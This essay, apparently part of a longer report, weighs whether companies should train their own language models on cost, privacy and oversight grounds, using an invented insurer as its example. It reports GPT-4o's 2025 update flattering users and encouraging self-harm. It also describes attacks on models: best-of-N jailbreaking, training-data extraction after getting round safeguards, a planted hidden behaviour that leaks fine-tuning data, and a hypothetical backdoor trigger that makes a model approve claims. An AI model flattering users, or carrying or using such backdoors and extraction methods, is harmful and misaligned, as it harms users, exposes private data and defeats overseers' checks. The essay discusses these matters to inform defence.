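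Thomson Reuters's model averaged 78.5% on the company's full set of tests, compared with 73.0% for its base model and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring rival in the comparison. Many of these tests are the company's own, but the average on seven public legal tests also rose, from the base model's 63.2 to 69.6. In blind comparisons, experts preferred Thomson's answers to those of five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. These comparisons favored Thomson, which could search licensed legal databases while the others could search only the web.

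Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as worth up to seven months of progress at the leading laboratories. This is impressive for a team of about thirty, but a company willing to wait seven months might have got much of the same improvement from another developer's next model. The better reason to do the work is that the company can repeat it on each new base model, if the gains from its own data persist as base models improve.

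Hron told Lorica that Thomson accounts for 5% to 10% of model use in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, mostly for reviewing large sets of documents such as the contracts in a merger. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models still handle much of the rest. A company with fewer documents to review would have to recover its costs from much less use.

### Cursor, C3 AI, Cisco and Reddit

Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing software with AI, went further than Thomson Reuters in building its own training equipment. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several open models, partly on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and chose Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a mixture of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning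 on programming tasks.

For those tasks, Cursor used infrastructure that the 6ND rule doesn't cover. It recreated its own product many times, running each attempt on a separate virtual computer with the tools a real user's session would have. Its system could manage hundreds of thousands of these computers in one cluster. The training chips were spread over three regions, and another company, Fireworks AI, ran the copies of the model that made the attempts.

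Composer 2's gain is clearest on the work Cursor most wanted to improve, as measured by Cursor's own test. On CursorBench, which Cursor draws from its engineers' work, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for its base model, Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 but cost more to run. The gain is less clear on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software faults. Composer 2 scored 73.7, and Cursor measured Kimi K2.5 at 65.1, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 in its own set-up.

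Lorica describes three cheaper projects, one of them at C3 AI, the software firm where retrieval failed on the in-house system. C3 AI credits the work to a small data-science group and has repeated the process for five generations of models. It already had the code, documentation and user feedback to train on. Its model now handles coding, documentation and customer support specific to C3's products.

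Cisco, which makes networking equipment, continued training the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on billions of tokens about computer security. By the rule, training on ten billion tokens would take only about 1,100 A100-hours, which would cost about $2,000. Choosing the text and checking the results must have cost far more.

Amazon sold Reddit most of what it needed to train its own model. Nova Forge, which Amazon launched in December 2025 at $100,000 a year, gives customers partly trained versions of Amazon's Nova models and the tools to continue training them with their own data mixed in. Reddit wanted a model tailored to its communities that could help moderate them. It reports that the result misses fewer threats and replaces several older models. But customers run the finished model on Amazon's cloud, so Reddit gained more control over how the model was trained than over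 what happens to it later.

### Training as a service

Other services let customers keep what they train. With Tinker, from Thinking Machines, a developer writes the training procedure, and Thinking Machines runs it on its own chips and charges by the token. Tinker trains small LoRA additions to open models, and customers can download the results. Mistral Forge is for companies that want deeper changes and more help making them.

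Oumi, a start-up in Seattle, launched a service in August 2026 that retrains a customer's model on data from the model's use. Customers can export the weights, the training data and the recipe, according to PYMNTS's *Companies Want to Own Their AI, Not Rent It* (2026). Oumi also says a general model can cost five to ten times as much to run as a specialised one. That is plausible for a narrow task, but Oumi has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells specialised models.

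Such services have removed a major obstacle. In 2022 Venigalla and Li had to explain how their platform restarted a training run after a chip failed, because a customer might otherwise have lost days of work. Thinking Machines handles such failures for Tinker's customers. The services do less to reduce the other costs that Thomson Reuters faced. Calder could rent the chips and the training software, but it would still need to take experienced claims handlers away from their usual work to judge which of two assessments is better.

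### Renting is getting cheaper too

The most serious economic objection to a company owning its model is that using another company's keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). Since 2023 that cost has fallen by an average of 47% per quarter. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8% of what it was (0.53⁴).

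Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) reports that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. That price drop is much faster than thirteen-fold a year. Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by about 66% a quarter, and the fall slows after two years, according to *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

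The exact rate is uncertain. Epoch cautions that some developers may train their models with these tests in mind, and the data cover only three years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates from earlier studies that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even the lowest estimate would undermine a business plan that assumed steady prices.

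Suppose Calder assesses 300,000 claims a year and a rented model charges 10 cents for each draft. It would pay $30,000 a year. A small project to build its own model might cost $600,000, mostly in salaries, so it could not pay for itself through a lower bill even if the model then ran for nothing. At Epoch's average rate, the same quality of draft would cost Calder about $2,300 the following year. (All the figures for Calder are invented, but a real insurer could put in its own.)

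An owned model also gets cheaper to run, but more slowly if its owner doesn't update it. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI performance has fallen about six times as fast as the price of computing. A company that keeps the same weights benefits only from cheaper computing and better software for running the model. To benefit from better models, it has to train again from a newer base model, as Thomson Reuters and C3 AI have done repeatedly.

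In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) suggests that open models threaten the large laboratories less than they seem to, because the laboratories' newer models are cheaper as well as better. An advocate of ownership could answer that open models are also part of the fall in prices, so companies that build on them benefit too. Many customers also want the best model available, and its price need not fall thirteen-fold a year. Composer 2 and Thomson were both cheaper to run than rivals of similar ability when they appeared, at least on their owners' tests.

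On cost alone, it makes sense for a company to train its own model mainly if the model will do a lot of one kind of work, or if even an expensive general model does that work badly. Cursor and Thomson Reuters meet the first condition, and C3 AI meets the second. Most companies of Calder's size probably meet neither, and would need another reason, such as privacy, to pay for their own model.

### Adapting a model and building one

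At the leading laboratories, by contrast, costs are rising. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 the computation used to train the most advanced language models has grown five-fold a year, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that went on serving customers, but at that rate Anthropic would spend the equivalent of the whole budget for Thomson in about nine hours. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest today, costs $38 billion to build and equip.

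Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who leads AI research at Thomson Reuters, does not claim that his method closes this gap. He said of training from scratch, "With a billion dollars, that might just produce something that is competitive", in Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*. He argues that a company can skip this stage because someone else has paid for it.

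Cursor's later history suggests how far that can take a company. By mid-2026 its annualised revenue was nearly $2.6 billion, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026). Few firms outside the laboratories had trained a better model for their own use. Yet when Cursor announced a training partnership with SpaceX in April, it said it had been "bottlenecked by compute". SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August for $60 billion, according to Moon's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026).

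In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had already described the next model, which would have 1.5 trillion weights. The two companies had trained it from scratch on more than 100,000 chips, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹* (2026). Thomson Reuters never had more than 368 chips. Cursor no doubt had other reasons to sell, including the $60 billion price. But it gained the means to build a base model by becoming part of a much larger company, whereas MosaicML had envisioned companies doing so independently.

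Many organisations can therefore afford to train a useful model by adapting an existing one. Almost any firm can fine-tune a model, and a firm with good data and a few capable engineers can do continued pre-training. A project as thorough as Thomson Reuters' may suit the larger companies in each industry, which might then supply the others. Hron told reporters that law firms had already asked about fine-tuning Thomson with their own data. That would make Thomson Reuters another developer that other firms depend on.

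Pre-training a competitive general model has become less accessible since 2022. Companies that adapt existing models therefore depend on a few developers continuing to publish the weights of strong ones. If Alibaba and the other developers stopped, Thomson Reuters could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but it would have no newer model to build on in its next round of training.

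## Privacy: what training in-house protects and what it does not

If Calder Mutual cannot justify its own model on cost, it will most likely argue, as the advocates do, that training in-house keeps its data private. Its claims files hold medical letters, bank details and fraud investigators' notes. Running the model in-house protects these documents by keeping them where outsiders cannot read them, but training the model on them can expose them, because the model may store passages and repeat them to whoever uses it.

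### The path of a document sent to a rented model

Suppose a handler at Calder sends a rented model a surveyor's report with a claimant's medical letter attached. Calder's software encrypts the text in transit, and the provider's servers decrypt it because a model ordinarily needs readable text. The answer comes back within seconds, but what happens to the provider's copy depends on the contract.

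Under its standard API terms for businesses, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to look for abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. When a customer uploads examples for fine-tuning or stores documents for retrieval, OpenAI keeps them until the customer deletes them. A company that fine-tunes through a provider can therefore leave more data with that provider than one that only sends prompts.

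The contract also determines whether the provider may train on the letter. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic makes a similar promise to businesses. Personal accounts have different terms. Anthropic keeps a consumer's conversations for five years if the consumer allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. If a handler pastes the letter into a personal account, Calder's contract does not cover it.

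A court can require a company to keep data past its scheduled deletion date. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of conversations that users had deleted themselves. The requirement to preserve new logs ended in late September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI said the preservation order did not apply to API customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep prompts or responses after answering a request.

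Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider agrees not to keep most of a customer's data. OpenAI offers this only to customers it approves. It still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and its machines may hold encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours so that repeated prompts run faster. If the model passes text to another company's tool, that company's rules apply.

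| What can happen to the document | Standard API terms | Zero data retention | Open-weight model on the company's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's computers process readable text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another company stores a copy | Usually, for up to 30 days or longer | Only in narrow exceptions | No |
| Another company's staff read it | Possibly, if software flags it | Only in narrow exceptions | No |
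| Another company trains on it | Only if the customer agrees | Only if the customer agrees | No |
| A court obtains it from another company | Yes, while a copy exists | There is little to obtain | No, but a court can order the company itself to produce it |
| Another company changes the terms | Yes | Yes | No |

A contract can cover the middle rows, but the first and last require the company to hold the weights on machines it controls. Calder gets everything in the right-hand column by downloading an open-weight model and running it unchanged, so this privacy benefit comes almost entirely from hosting the model rather than training it.

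Hosting a model also carries privacy risks. If Calder rents the machines from a cloud company, its data again passes through another company's computers, although hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory can reduce what the host could see. Calder's logs can leak, and curious colleagues can read them. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer of the cybersecurity adviser Optiv, described the choice as "trading control for responsibility" in Forlini's *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026).

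Training can even increase the number of people who see the data. Someone has to gather the archive, clean it and check samples, and that person may never have had reason to open a claims file before. Thomson Reuters used an outside firm to help select its training data.

### The 2026 dispute over retention

Until June 2026, a bank or hospital with a zero-retention agreement could apply it to any of Anthropic's generally available models. Then Anthropic released its Mythos-class models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that from 9 June the company would keep every prompt to these models, and every response, for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that their negotiated zero-retention agreements would not cover this traffic and that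 they could not opt out of the retention.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Software that checks each request and then discards it cannot connect the attempts. Espionage and extortion campaigns can likewise span multiple accounts. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one for reasons such as an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

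The safety reason is serious, and a company that runs its own model has no such monitoring unless it builds it. Many customers still objected. A consultant whose firm works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that companies had an "almost allergic reaction". Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

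In July two chief executives extended the complaint from storing companies' data to learning from it. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data software to governments and large companies, said on CNBC that the leading laboratories were "stealing the weights & alpha of my business", as the investor Tunguz quotes him. ("Alpha" is investors' term for an edge over the market.) Satya Nadella of Microsoft wrote that companies give up knowledge as well as money for AI, because they must reveal what they know to make it useful. He considers their corrections the most valuable part of that knowledge. When a Calder handler rewrites a poor draft, the rewrite records an experienced handler's knowledge that the model lacked. Nolan noted that Karp, like Nadella, sells the remedy he recommended, in Karp's case a platform that lets a company use any model without exposing its data.

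On 19 August, OpenAI responded to customers' worries about retention with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The company promised to keep offering zero retention for its most capable models and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns of misuse across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's policy. Under the plan, the customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls, automated software examines related requests together, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate the alert and decide whether to share more.

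The records still exist, however. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by Convective, a consultancy that advises companies on such contracts, explains that the system writes encrypted copies of selected prompts and responses to the customer's own storage, where the customer must leave them for 30 days. A court that wanted Calder's prompts from last week could now ask Calder for them.

Anthropic changed course on 1 September, when its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar arrangement, designed with more than 100 customers. Activity data stays in the customer's cloud account under the customer's encryption keys, Anthropic's software searches it for signs of serious misuse, and the customer's own staff review the flags. Eligible customers could have zero retention in the meantime. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy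 for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The default retention period remains 30 days and also applies to Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

Both laboratories deny that any of this was about training. Anthropic wrote in September that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission "and never will", and OpenAI repeated in August that it does so only when a customer opts in. Nolan's account of the two executives' warnings gives no example of either laboratory breaking its promise. But the promises do not rule out other ways of learning from customers. OpenAI's terms distinguish a customer's content from "system data" such as usage statistics. A laboratory could learn from statistics alone that insurers had tripled their use of its models for claims,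 and decide to build a claims product. Forlini reports that many data security experts suspect the laboratories have such subtle ways to learn from customers.

In this dispute, the providers' power to change their terms is a better argument for ownership than the accusation of theft. Anthropic changed its terms three times in less than six months and says it may withdraw the temporary zero-retention arrangement. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to end a customer's eligibility for zero retention on a particular model. It may then store encrypted logs that its staff will not read unless the law requires it or, for suspected severe risks, let staff read what its software flags. A company running an open-weight model would not have had to follow any of these changes.

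### How a model stores its training data

Training pushes a model to predict all of its training text, including private details. If a claims file contains a ten-digit account number, a model that can only guess gives each digit a probability of one in ten. The number then adds about 23 to the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Because no rule of grammar or insurance helps predict the digits, the model can reduce that error only by memorizing the number. It may then complete the number for anyone who types the words that came before it.

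Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that outsiders could extract memorised training text from a model. They generated hundreds of thousands of samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, selected 1,800 to which the model assigned unusually high probability, and checked these against the training data. Of these, 604 were memorised, and some contained names, phone numbers and addresses of real people. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that memorisation rises with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. On a sample weighted towards repeated text, a model of six billion weights completed 33% of passages when given the preceding 50 tokens and 65% when given the preceding 450.

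That history concerns pre-training, where each document is a tiny part of a vast collection. A company's fine-tuning data is at greater risk of being memorised. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), by Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a 7-billion-weight model could hold 25 billion bits. Fifteen trillion tokens of web text, at a rough 3 bits each, would need nearly two thousand times as much, so the model has to generalise. Calder's two thousand example claims total 4 million tokens, or about 12 million bits, while a modest LoRA addition of 17 million weights might hold 60 million bits. The estimate comes from whole models trained from scratch, so it is only a guide to LoRA, but it suggests that limited capacity will not prevent a small training set from being memorised.

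Fine-tuned models can leak sensitive data at high rates under unfavourable conditions. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Data Memorization Risks in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned several fairly small models on text in which sensitive details recurred. Leakage rose from between 0 and 5% to between 60 and 75%. The repetition contributed to this increase, and a careful company would see less leakage. But claims archives are also repetitive, since the same policyholder's name, address and account number appear in every letter on the file.

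The developer of an open-weight model can make it leak more of the private data that a company later uses to fine-tune it. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, simulates a dishonest developer who publishes a model with a hidden behaviour. After a second party fine-tuned the model on 5,000 private examples, the developer could send it ordinary queries and recover up to 76.3% of the questions in those examples word for word. The experiment shows that the attack works, but it is not evidence that any developer has used it.

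Refusals give limited protection. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, though only 4% from GPT-4.1. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that fine-tuning could bring back text a model had stopped reproducing. They trained GPT-4o and two other models to expand plot summaries into prose, and the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Famous novels appear on the web in many copies, so nobody should expect the same rate for a surveyor's report. But if a company trains a model in stages, the model might appear to have lost the claims files from the first stage and then reproduce them after an unrelated later one.

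An attacker may be able to learn something private without extracting the training text. In membership inference, someone who already has a record tries to tell whether the model was trained on it. In a simple test, if the fine-tuned model gives the record a much higher probability than the base model does, the record was probably in the training set. If Calder trains a model only on claims that it investigated for fraud, finding that a claim was in the training set reveals that Calder suspected the claimant.

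Researchers score membership inference attacks by the chance that they rank a record from the training set above one from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried a strong, compute-intensive attack on pre-trained models of up to a billion weights, and it scored below 0.7 in realistic conditions. Fu, Wang and colleagues had reached about 0.9 against fine-tuned models in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (2024). The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the higher score against fine-tuned models is consistent with the limits on how much a model can store.

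### A model trained on personnel files

Ordinary employees, as well as attackers, can extract the data. Suppose Calder, a company with 900 employees, wants an assistant that can answer questions about working there. Somebody adds the personnel folder to the training data because it has the best examples of how the company writes contracts, references and warning letters. On Calder's file server, only the personnel department can open the whole folder, and other employees can open only their own files.

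Training a model on company files discards the permissions that controlled who could read them. Every file makes small changes to the same weights, and no part of the weights is labelled with who may read it. When any employee asks a question, the software runs all the weights. A team leader who asks for a sample warning about lateness may get one containing a real colleague's name and dates. He has done nothing wrong, and the file server has no record that he opened anything. An employee who wants to find out a colleague's salary can ask the model and keep rephrasing the question.

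Calder could train the model to refuse questions about individuals, or filter its answers. Either would catch the obvious cases but would not restore the old rule, because the filter would have to detect a private fact in any wording and check whether the employee asking may see it. Calder could instead train a separate LoRA addition for each group of staff and load the personnel one only for the personnel department. That would work for three or four departments, but not for a folder in which each of 900 people may see one file.

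Retrieval preserves file permissions because the documents stay in their files instead of being trained into the model. The software searches only the files that the employee may open. The team leader's request would return the blank template and his own record. The model can still repeat whatever is in its prompt, but the prompt includes only documents he could have opened himself.

### De-duplication, and leaving facts to retrieval

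The easiest way to reduce memorisation is to remove repeated text before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on de-duplicated text reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often, with no loss of quality. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) explained why this helps so much in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*. On average, models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once.

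De-duplication works less well on a company's records than on the web. Exact matching will not connect two letters that share only a bank account. Even after de-duplication, training for several passes shows the model each remaining record several times. The synthetic rephrasing that Thomson Reuters used for about a third of its text may also work against de-duplication, since each new version repeats the original's facts. This repetition matters far more for medical letters than for court judgments, which are already public. A model can also memorise a record that appears only once, as GPT-2 did in some cases.

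Calder could go further and keep personal facts out of training by replacing the names and numbers in its claims with invented ones. The model would still learn how an assessment is written, and retrieval would supply the facts of the claim being assessed. The model would miss some useful information in the archive, such as which repair firms tend to overcharge, but for most insurers this seems a good trade-off. Replacing names does not make a file anonymous, however, because other details can still identify a person. If Calder insures only one lighthouse, for example, a claim for a burst pipe there identifies the owner.

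### Differential privacy

Filtering depends on knowing which details are sensitive. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record on the finished model, whatever the record contains. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure, which involves chance and so produces a range of possible models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

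$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

ε limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, with smaller values setting a tighter limit, and δ allows a tiny probability that the limit fails. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain claim was in the training set. Ignoring δ, studying the model can raise his confidence to at most about 52% if ε = 0.1 and 88% if ε = 2. If ε = 8, the maximum is more than 99.9%. Real attacks usually fall well short of these limits.

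The usual method, which Abadi, Chu and colleagues set out in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), changes each step of training:

1. The software draws a random batch of B records and computes, for each record separately, the adjustment to the weights that the record calls for.
2. If an adjustment is larger than a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to C, so no record can pull harder than that.
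3. It adds the adjustments together and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It divides the result by B, changes the weights and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

In symbols, with g<sub>i</sub> for the adjustment from record i and σ for the amount of noise, the step uses

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

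A bank account number that appears in one record has one small effect on the model, which the noise hides. The format of an insurance letter has a similar effect in every record, and those effects add up. The software adds the noise once per batch, so with the same σ, a batch of 10,000 records has a hundredth as much noise per record as a batch of 100. A company with two thousand examples cannot form a batch of 10,000, so it must accept a worse model or a weaker guarantee. Processing each record separately also takes more memory and computing time.

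Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much ability a language model can lose when it is trained entirely with differential privacy. Google trained its one billion weights from scratch with ε = 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. When Google's researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens from a training document, they detected no memorisation in its continuation. But Google judged it only about as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma scored about 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against about 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size.

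The guarantee is also narrow, because Google applied it to single sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model can still learn a fact that recurs in many sequences, though a fact in only one leaves almost no trace. A Calder customer with ten claims of 2,000 tokens each would fill about twenty sequences. The limits multiply, so for that customer ε rises from 2 to 40. The limit is then e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷, which is too high to give meaningful protection. To protect each customer, Calder would have to count all of a customer's files as one record. It would then have fewer records and need more noise to reach the same ε.

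Privacy reduces accuracy less when a company fine-tunes a model that has already learned language from public text. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) reached 87.8% accuracy on a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences with ε = 6.7, against 90.2% without privacy. They had hundreds of thousands of examples, and the model only had to choose among three labels. Drafting an assessment is harder, but for a company with a large archive, private fine-tuning is more realistic than training a private model from scratch.

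### Deleting one person's data

A former customer asks Calder to erase everything it holds about her, as European data-protection law allows in many circumstances. Calder can delete her claims from the file server and the retrieval store that afternoon, but it has no comparable way to delete them from a model trained on them. Training on her files changed many of the model's weights slightly, and every later training step built on those changes. Subtracting her contribution at the end would therefore not recreate the model Calder would have had without her.

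The certain way to remove a person's data from a model is to train it again without that data. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, describes a way to reduce the work. The company divides its data into, say, twenty parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To erase a person whose records are all in one part, it retrains only the model for that part. The drawback for language models is that each of the twenty models learns from only a twentieth of the data, and the company has to run them all.

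Approximate methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted text. They take little computation, but it is hard to tell whether they remove the text from the model or only stop the model from producing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. With methods also designed to preserve general ability, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, which companies often do to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%.

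Even removing some people's details from the training data and retraining the model can expose other people's details. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) did this and could sometimes extract details that they could not extract before. A company that retrains to honour one person's deletion request may therefore need to test whether the new model reveals anyone else's details.

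The time and money this takes depend on where the company put the data. If Calder's claims went only into a small LoRA addition, it can discard the addition and train another in an hour or two for a few dollars. If they went into continued pre-training on the scale of Thomson Reuters', meeting the same request would take about 36,000 chip-hours, and Calder would have to repeat all the post-training. It would also have to trace every backup, merged model and later version made from the old weights.

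## Oversight: who can see into a company's model and who no longer can

To honour a deletion request, Calder Mutual has to know which claims went into which version of its model. A customer renting a model cannot get comparable information about the provider's training data. Advocates of ownership count this knowledge as a benefit of owning a model, and their third premise is that a company with the weights can oversee its model better than a customer can oversee a rented one.

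"Oversight" here covers three relationships. A company oversees its model by checking what the model does and correcting it. A provider oversees its customers by watching for people who use a rented model to cause harm. The public oversees both kinds of company through regulators, researchers and journalists. If Calder stops renting and runs its own model, it can see more of the model. But the provider can no longer see what Calder does with it, and outsiders can no longer query the model Calder relies on.

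### What the weights let an owner do

A company that owns its model can choose and record the data it trains on. Frankle told The Cognitive Revolution that, roughly, "your model is what you put into it", so a model trained on web pages full of advertisements will put advertisements into its sentences. Suppose Calder's model keeps recommending the same roofing firm. Calder can search its training files, find that one branch used only that firm for ten years, and retrain the model without that branch's letters.

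Cursor corrected its model during training. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use the command line for everything. The team watched for such habits and sometimes added rewards to discourage them. A customer who finds such a habit in a rented model can complain to the provider or add instructions to the prompt.

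An owner can also keep a version of its model unchanged. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to the earlier version, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Providers often let business customers request a dated version, but the customer has to trust that the provider hasn't changed the system around it. When Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with rented models, they could not rule out that a provider had added hidden instructions or routed some requests differently.

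A model's output depends on its weights, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the random choices between likely tokens and the software that runs the model. To rerun a claim from March exactly, Calder has to save all of these, not only the weights. Even small differences in software can matter. Cursor found that slight numerical differences between its training and serving software could send the same token through different parts of the model.

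A frozen version also keeps its faults. OpenAI's users got the GPT-4o fix without doing anything. If somebody finds a way to make Calder's model approve false claims, Calder has to notice the problem and fix it.

Calder can switch off its model at any time, and no model supplier can do so against its wishes. But Calder can switch off only the copies it controls. Thomson Reuters published the weights of the smaller Thomson model and cannot recall them. Nor can OpenAI recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Even switching off an in-house model requires a plan for how the handlers will work the next morning if the model drafts every assessment.

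Testing is also easier for a company that owns its model. When Cursor ran a public test of coding agents on rented models, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex, and Cursor had to score them as failures. An owner can turn off its own filters, run a million attempts overnight and deliberately damage a copy of the model to see what happens.

### Black-box and white-box access

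The usual terms for these differences come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access, which the table applies to a customer, an owner and the public.

| Access | What an examiner can do | Customer of a rented model | Company that adapted an open-weight model | Public, if the company keeps its model private |
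|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Yes, within the provider's terms | Yes, without limits | Only if the company offers the model in a product |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| White-box | Read and change everything inside the model, and fine-tune it | No, though some providers sell fine-tuning | Yes | No |
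| Outside-the-box | Study the training data, code, records and internal test results | Only what the provider publishes | For its own training, but rarely for the base model's | Only what the company publishes |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss a lot because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose someone has trained a hidden trigger into a model, so that it approves any claim containing a certain ten-digit number. A tester who tried one number a second would need more than 300 years to try them all. A tester with the weights can calculate how each small change to the input would alter the probability of approval, and use the results to guide the search. A well-hidden trigger may still escape detection. The tester can also fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out abilities that its refusals conceal.

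A black-box tester also cannot tell a model's behavior apart from the effects of the filters around it. When Chen and colleagues compared how well models resisted attacks, they left out the proprietary models because an undisclosed filter might have produced the refusals.

Black-box access is enough for some questions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. If a regulator wants to know whether Calder's model offers less to people in poorer districts, it can send pairs of claims that differ only in the address and compare the offers, and access to the weights would add little.

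The table's last row complicates the ownership argument, because a company that adapted an open-weight model has complete access to the weights but hardly any to the base model's history. In Casper, Ezell and colleagues' scheme, white-box access does not allow an examiner to evaluate the training data or the developer's methods. Only a company that trains a model from scratch has full access to both its weights and its history.

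### Reading a model's activations

Frankle doubted in 2023 that anyone could know what happens inside a neural network. Researchers have since made some progress. While a model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which the model's owner can record. People can't understand these lists by reading them, so researchers have recently tried to translate them into words.

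One method, the natural language autoencoder, uses two additional models. A verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. A reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the error as small as possible:

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the verbaliser to include what the activation contains. But the formula does not require the description to be true or useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) note in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that a verbaliser could also do well by repeating the text the model just read.

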